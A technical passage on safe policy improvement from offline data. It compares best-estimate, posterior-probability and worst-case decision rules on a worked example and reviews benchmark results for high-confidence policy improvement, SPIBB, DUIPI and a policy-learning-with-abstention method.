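They tested it on a simple choice between actions, two grid problems and a simulated robot arm. For each task, they generated 200 datasets and counted how often the interval for a policy's value contained the true value. This share was close to the intended level, and the intervals stayed narrow. The test uses the "over datasets" meaning of confidence, and they did not draw the environments from their own prior, so it is more demanding than the simulation test described earlier. With 200 datasets, a measured share of 95% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

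The test covers the value of one policy at a time, so it doesn't validate the probability that one policy beats another. BayesDICE computes that probability by treating the policies' values as independent. Reweighting also cannot remove hidden confounding, because the weights depend only on the recorded states and actions. Fellows and colleagues extend their criticism of tuning in the real environment to methods of this general kind.

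## What the three rules do with the same data

Applying the three decision rules to the two-step example shows how much data each requires for a switch from the baseline to the candidate. The baseline takes action a, the candidate takes action b, and either action may lead to state G, where the reward is 1 or 0. The margin is 0.05, and the probability rule and the worst-case rule are both set at 95%.

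| Dataset | Action a reached G | Action b reached G | G paid 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 8 of 10 | 54 of 68 |
| B | 60 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 62 of 78 |
| C | 600 of 1,000 | 180 of 200 | 620 of 780 |

Dataset B is the one from the earlier sections. Dataset A has half as many tries of action b as B, and dataset C has ten times B's counts.

The best estimate is the gain in the maximum-likelihood model. For A, it is 0.794 × (0.80 − 0.60), or 0.16. The probability of improvement is computed by integrating numerically over the posterior, with uniform priors. The worst case uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each of the three observed shares. Each interval gets a third of the 5% error, so after n tries it extends √(ln 120 / (2n)) on either side. The worst model combines the lowest plausible p_b with the highest plausible p_a, then uses the plausible q that makes the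 gain lowest.

| Dataset | Estimated gain | Probability of gaining at least 0.05 | Worst-case difference | Rules that switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.76 | −0.44 | Best estimate |
| B | 0.24 | 0.98 | −0.19 | Best estimate, probability |
| C | 0.24 | above 0.999 | +0.10 | All three |

Averaging over the posterior instead of using a single model lowers the estimated gain in A to 0.12, which is still enough to switch. But the candidate has a 24% chance of missing the margin and a 13% chance of being worse than the baseline.

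### How often each rule would switch

The rules also differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. Suppose the records of action a and of G stay as they are in B, and the analyst collects 20 new tries of action b. The best-estimate rule switches if at least 14 of those tries reach G, and the probability rule switches if at least 18 do.

| True chance that b reaches G | Best estimate switches | Probability rule switches | Worst-case rule switches |
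|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no gain) | 25% | 0.4% | never |
| 0.9 (gain of 0.24) | over 99% | 68% | never |

The best-estimate rule adopts a useless candidate a quarter of the time. The probability rule almost never does, but it misses a large real gain in about a third of datasets. The worst-case rule would reject the candidate even if all 20 tries succeeded, because the lower end of the interval for p_b would be 0.65, which is below the upper end of the interval for p_a, 0.75.

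### How much of the caution comes from loose bounds

Exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) intervals with the same share of the error are narrower than Hoeffding's. For dataset B they are:

| Unknown | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| p_a | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| p_b | 0.55 to 1 | 0.63 to 0.99 |
| q | 0.62 to 0.97 | 0.66 to 0.89 |

With the exact intervals, the worst-case difference rises from −0.19 to −0.07, so the rule still keeps the baseline. The fifth percentile of the gain under the posterior is about +0.09, which means the exact intervals close a little over two-fifths of the gap between the worst case and that percentile.

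Most of the rest comes from combining unlikely values. To decide only whether the candidate is better, the analyst can ignore q and use the whole 5% for a lower limit on p_b and an upper limit on p_a. These limits are 0.683 and 0.697, so the candidate still loses narrowly in the worst model, although it is almost certainly better.

Tighter bounds have more effect on how much data is needed. If the proportions in B stayed the same, the worst-case rule would need nearly five times the counts with Hoeffding intervals, but about two and a half times with exact ones. Wienhöft and colleagues found a similar saving with SPIBB, a method that copies the baseline where records are scarce. On a small grid problem, SPIBB started improving on the baseline with about half as much data when it used their tightest bound instead of the original one.

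### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tests the candidate without modelling the environment, by reweighting the recorded episodes with importance sampling. An episode's weight is the product of one ratio per step, the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action divided by that of the policy that produced the data. Multiplying the episode's total reward by this weight gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's value. The method adopts the candidate only if a lower confidence limit computed from these estimates reaches a level the user has chosen, such as the baseline's value.

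Suppose that whoever collected dataset B chose action b at random with probability 1/6, and that G paid 48 times after action a and 14 times after action b. Episodes with action b get a weight of 6 and the others get 0. The candidate's estimated value is 6 × 14/120 = 0.70, against 0.48 for the baseline. But a one-sided t-test gives a 95% lower limit of 0.41, which is below 0.48, so this rule keeps the baseline. The posterior calculation favors the candidate more strongly, partly because it uses all 78 visits to G to estimate q, whereas the reweighted estimate uses only the 18 that followed action b.

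Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the lower limit:

- a concentration inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution but is very cautious;
- a t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed;
- a bootstrap, which recomputes the average on 2,000 random resamples of the data.

All three rules were tested 100,000 times on samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution, with a target error rate of 5%. The concentration inequality produced no errors. The t-test was too conservative with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% with larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size.

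The method uses a fifth of the episodes to search for a candidate policy and the rest to test it once, so the policy isn't tested on the data used to select it. The guarantee does not depend on a prior, but it weakens if the environment changes.

Long episodes are a problem for this method because it multiplies the weights from each step. If the candidate always takes an action that the baseline takes half the time, only about one ten-step episode in 1,024 counts, and its weight is 1,024. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the number of steps.

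### The SPIBB benchmark

Most published tests compare complete methods for building a policy, so the results depend on how each method searches as well as on how cautious it is. Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with four others:

- basic reinforcement learning, which takes the best policy in the maximum-likelihood model;
- a robust MDP method, which takes the policy with the best worst-case value;
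- a reward-adjusted MDP, which subtracts a penalty of κ/√N from the reward of an action with N records;
- high-confidence policy improvement, using the t-test.

Basic reinforcement learning uses the best-estimate rule, and the robust MDP uses the worst-case rule. No method in the benchmark counted how often the new policy beat the baseline across models drawn from the posterior.

The first test used a 5 × 5 grid with four directions of movement. The agent went in the chosen direction 75% of the time and received a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The baseline had a value of 0.4, and the best possible policy had a value of 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 episodes, trained a policy on each with every method, and repeated the process 100,000 times. They reported the mean value and the 1% CVaR, the average over the worst 1,000 runs.

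The reward-adjusted MDP and the SPIBB variant that is allowed to drop poorly recorded actions performed best on average, with the original SPIBB close behind. Basic reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average but fell well short of the best policy. The robust MDP did even worse. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal, because the area near the goal had few records and so looked risky.

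In the worst 1% of runs, the SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline, and high-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe. The reward-adjusted MDP sometimes failed badly on small datasets. Basic reinforcement learning had very bad runs even on some very large datasets, because the baseline took certain actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them. When the researchers collected the data with random actions instead, basic reinforcement learning became safe with 100 episodes, so its failures came largely from how unevenly a real baseline samples the actions.

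The second test used randomly generated MDPs, with 50 states according to the main text and 25 according to the appendix. Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline from nearly random to nearly optimal. With a poor baseline, basic reinforcement learning and the reward-adjusted MDP did best on both measures, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs, if the small loss their guarantee permits counts as safe.

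The choice of settings makes the methods harder to compare. The researchers used the best-performing setting for each rival, which for high-confidence policy improvement was a confidence level of only 10%. The published results for the robust and reward-adjusted methods leave out their safety test, which failed every time. On the grid, the reward-adjusted method worked well with κ = 0.003, behaved like basic reinforcement learning at 0.002 and avoided the goal at 0.004. The theoretical value was about 100. A hospital could tune κ this way only by trying policies on patients.

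*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* summarises a later benchmark by Nadjahi and colleagues on random MDPs. In that benchmark, SPIBB and its softer version were the most reliable methods and tied with the reward-adjusted MDP on mean performance. Sonabend-W and colleagues, whose method does use sampled models, did not compare it with SPIBB.

### Later tests of the same family

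*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) includes DUIPI, a method closer to the posterior approach. DUIPI uses a Dirichlet prior to approximate the mean and variance of each action's value, then subtracts a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. It does not sample models, ignores the correlations between values and assumes that each value is normally distributed. It also bounds the new policy's own value instead of its gain over the baseline.

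The researchers ran each method 10,000 times on random MDPs and on Wet Chicken, where a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall but starts again if it goes over. Methods that penalised uncertain actions generally had the best average performance, while the SPIBB family did better in the worst 1% of runs. On random MDPs, DUIPI did better than the SPIBB family in those worst runs when the datasets were large. It did poorly on Wet Chicken, apparently because it estimated the variances badly. It also chose actions with no records until the researchers added a rule against this.

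Basic reinforcement learning had a lower mean than several of the cautious methods, so even someone who cares only about the mean has a reason to allow for uncertainty when searching for a policy.

The settings in those tests maximised performance and gave no useful guarantee. Scholl and colleagues therefore repeated the Wet Chicken test with settings that guaranteed a minimum value with 99% confidence. They left out the original SPIBB. To limit its possible loss to 8, on a baseline worth about 30, it would have needed about 2.07 million visits per state-action pair at δ = 0.05. (They print 1.83 million, which is the figure for δ = 0.95.)

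They also corrected the softer version of SPIBB, after showing that an assumption behind its broader guarantee can fail at any discount factor. In their counterexample, a state leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Each end state gets about 1/n of the visits, so its error is about √n times larger, which exceeds the assumed limit when n is large. The corrected version accepts only changes that look beneficial on average under the estimated values.

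| Recorded steps | DUIPI, worst 1% | DUIPI, guaranteed | Corrected soft SPIBB, worst 1% | Corrected soft SPIBB, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 30.9 | 21.5 |
| 500,000 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 33.7 | 21.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 35.4 | 21.5 |

The baseline had a value of 29.5 and the best policy 43.1. With datasets of up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI only reproduced the baseline without its random actions. With 500,000 steps, it gained much more than the corrected SPIBB and guaranteed nearly all of that gain. All the guarantees held in every run, although the settings allowed 1% of them to fail. This is the closest these benchmarks come to comparing a posterior calculation with a worst-case bound. The posterior calculation made better use of large datasets, but it needed about 4,000 steps per state-action pair to do so.

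*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* compared SPIBB only with versions of itself. One version pools data from transitions that the analyst knows have the same probabilities, much as both actions in the two-step example share q. Over 1,024 runs per problem, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on a grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors. But it made the worst runs worse in some problems, because one bad estimate affected many states. Raising the minimum number of visits from 200 to 1,000 reduced this effect in rock-paper-scissors.

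### Counting how often a worse policy gets through

Neither the mean nor the CVaR measures how often a method adopts a policy that is worse than the baseline. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this rate in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, along with how often each method found a real improvement. They studied problems with one decision per person, such as whether to give a treatment.

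Their method works as follows.

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. In one half of the training set, find the policy with the highest estimated value and all the policies that do nearly as well.
3. For each of these near-best policies, abstain for any person on whom it disagrees with the best one. Use the other half of the training set to choose among the resulting policies, adding a small bonus for each abstention.
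4. Use the baseline's decision wherever the chosen policy abstains.
5. On the test set, adopt the policy if the lower confidence limit on its gain over the baseline is above zero. Otherwise, try a larger bonus, which leads to more abstentions.

The analyst fixes the list of bonuses in advance and divides the accepted 5% error among them.

Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstaining method with two forms of high-confidence policy improvement and with a simpler rule that picks the policy with the highest estimated value and applies the same final test. They used simulated data and repeated each setting 100 times. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstaining method's mistake rate was at or below 5%. The simpler rule did best with 500 people or fewer. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found improvements most often and gained the most when it switched.

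These results favour making partial changes where the data are clear, once there is enough data to identify those places. With only 100 repetitions, a measured mistake rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so small differences between methods in a single setting mean little. All four methods used tests that control the error rate over repeated datasets, and none used a posterior probability or a worst-case model.

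### Computing costs

The best-estimate rule needs the least computation to compare one candidate with one baseline, because it values both policies in a single model. In a problem the size of the Michigan study's, that takes about 300,000 arithmetic operations. The probability rule repeats the calculation for every sampled model, which still takes only seconds for 10,000 models.

The worst-case rule can take less computation or far more, depending on how the analyst applies it. Finding the candidate's lowest value and the baseline's highest value separately takes roughly 20 million operations with dynamic programming, but finding the worst difference between them within a single model is NP-hard. The two-step example is easy only because it has three unknown probabilities, few enough for the analyst to check every combination of their limits.

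Exact reasoning over unknown probabilities becomes slow even in small problems. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* describes an attempt to prove that the best policy on a grid never takes a particular action in one state. One solver took six hours to show that this could not be proved, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

SPIBB avoids the worst-case calculation and takes about as long as finding the best policy in a single model. Its full benchmark on finite MDPs ran on 100 processors for 24 hours, mainly because of the 100,000 repetitions. Adding a posterior test to the grid problem would have taken little computing time by comparison. With 25 states, evaluating two policies in 1,000 sampled models takes about 21 million operations, so testing one candidate on each of the million grid datasets would take one processor about six hours at a billion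 operations a second.

High-confidence policy improvement needs no model, and computing the weights takes only one pass through the records. Searching for a candidate that will pass the test takes more computation, and Thomas and colleagues list heavy computation as one of the method's main drawbacks. Laroche and colleagues left the bootstrap version out of their benchmark because it was too slow.

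Using neural networks increases computing time much more than the choice of rule does. Laroche and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter, with 10,000 recorded transitions. One run took about an hour on a graphics processor, with 20 minutes spent estimating how well the records covered each action, 25 training the network and 15 evaluating the policy.
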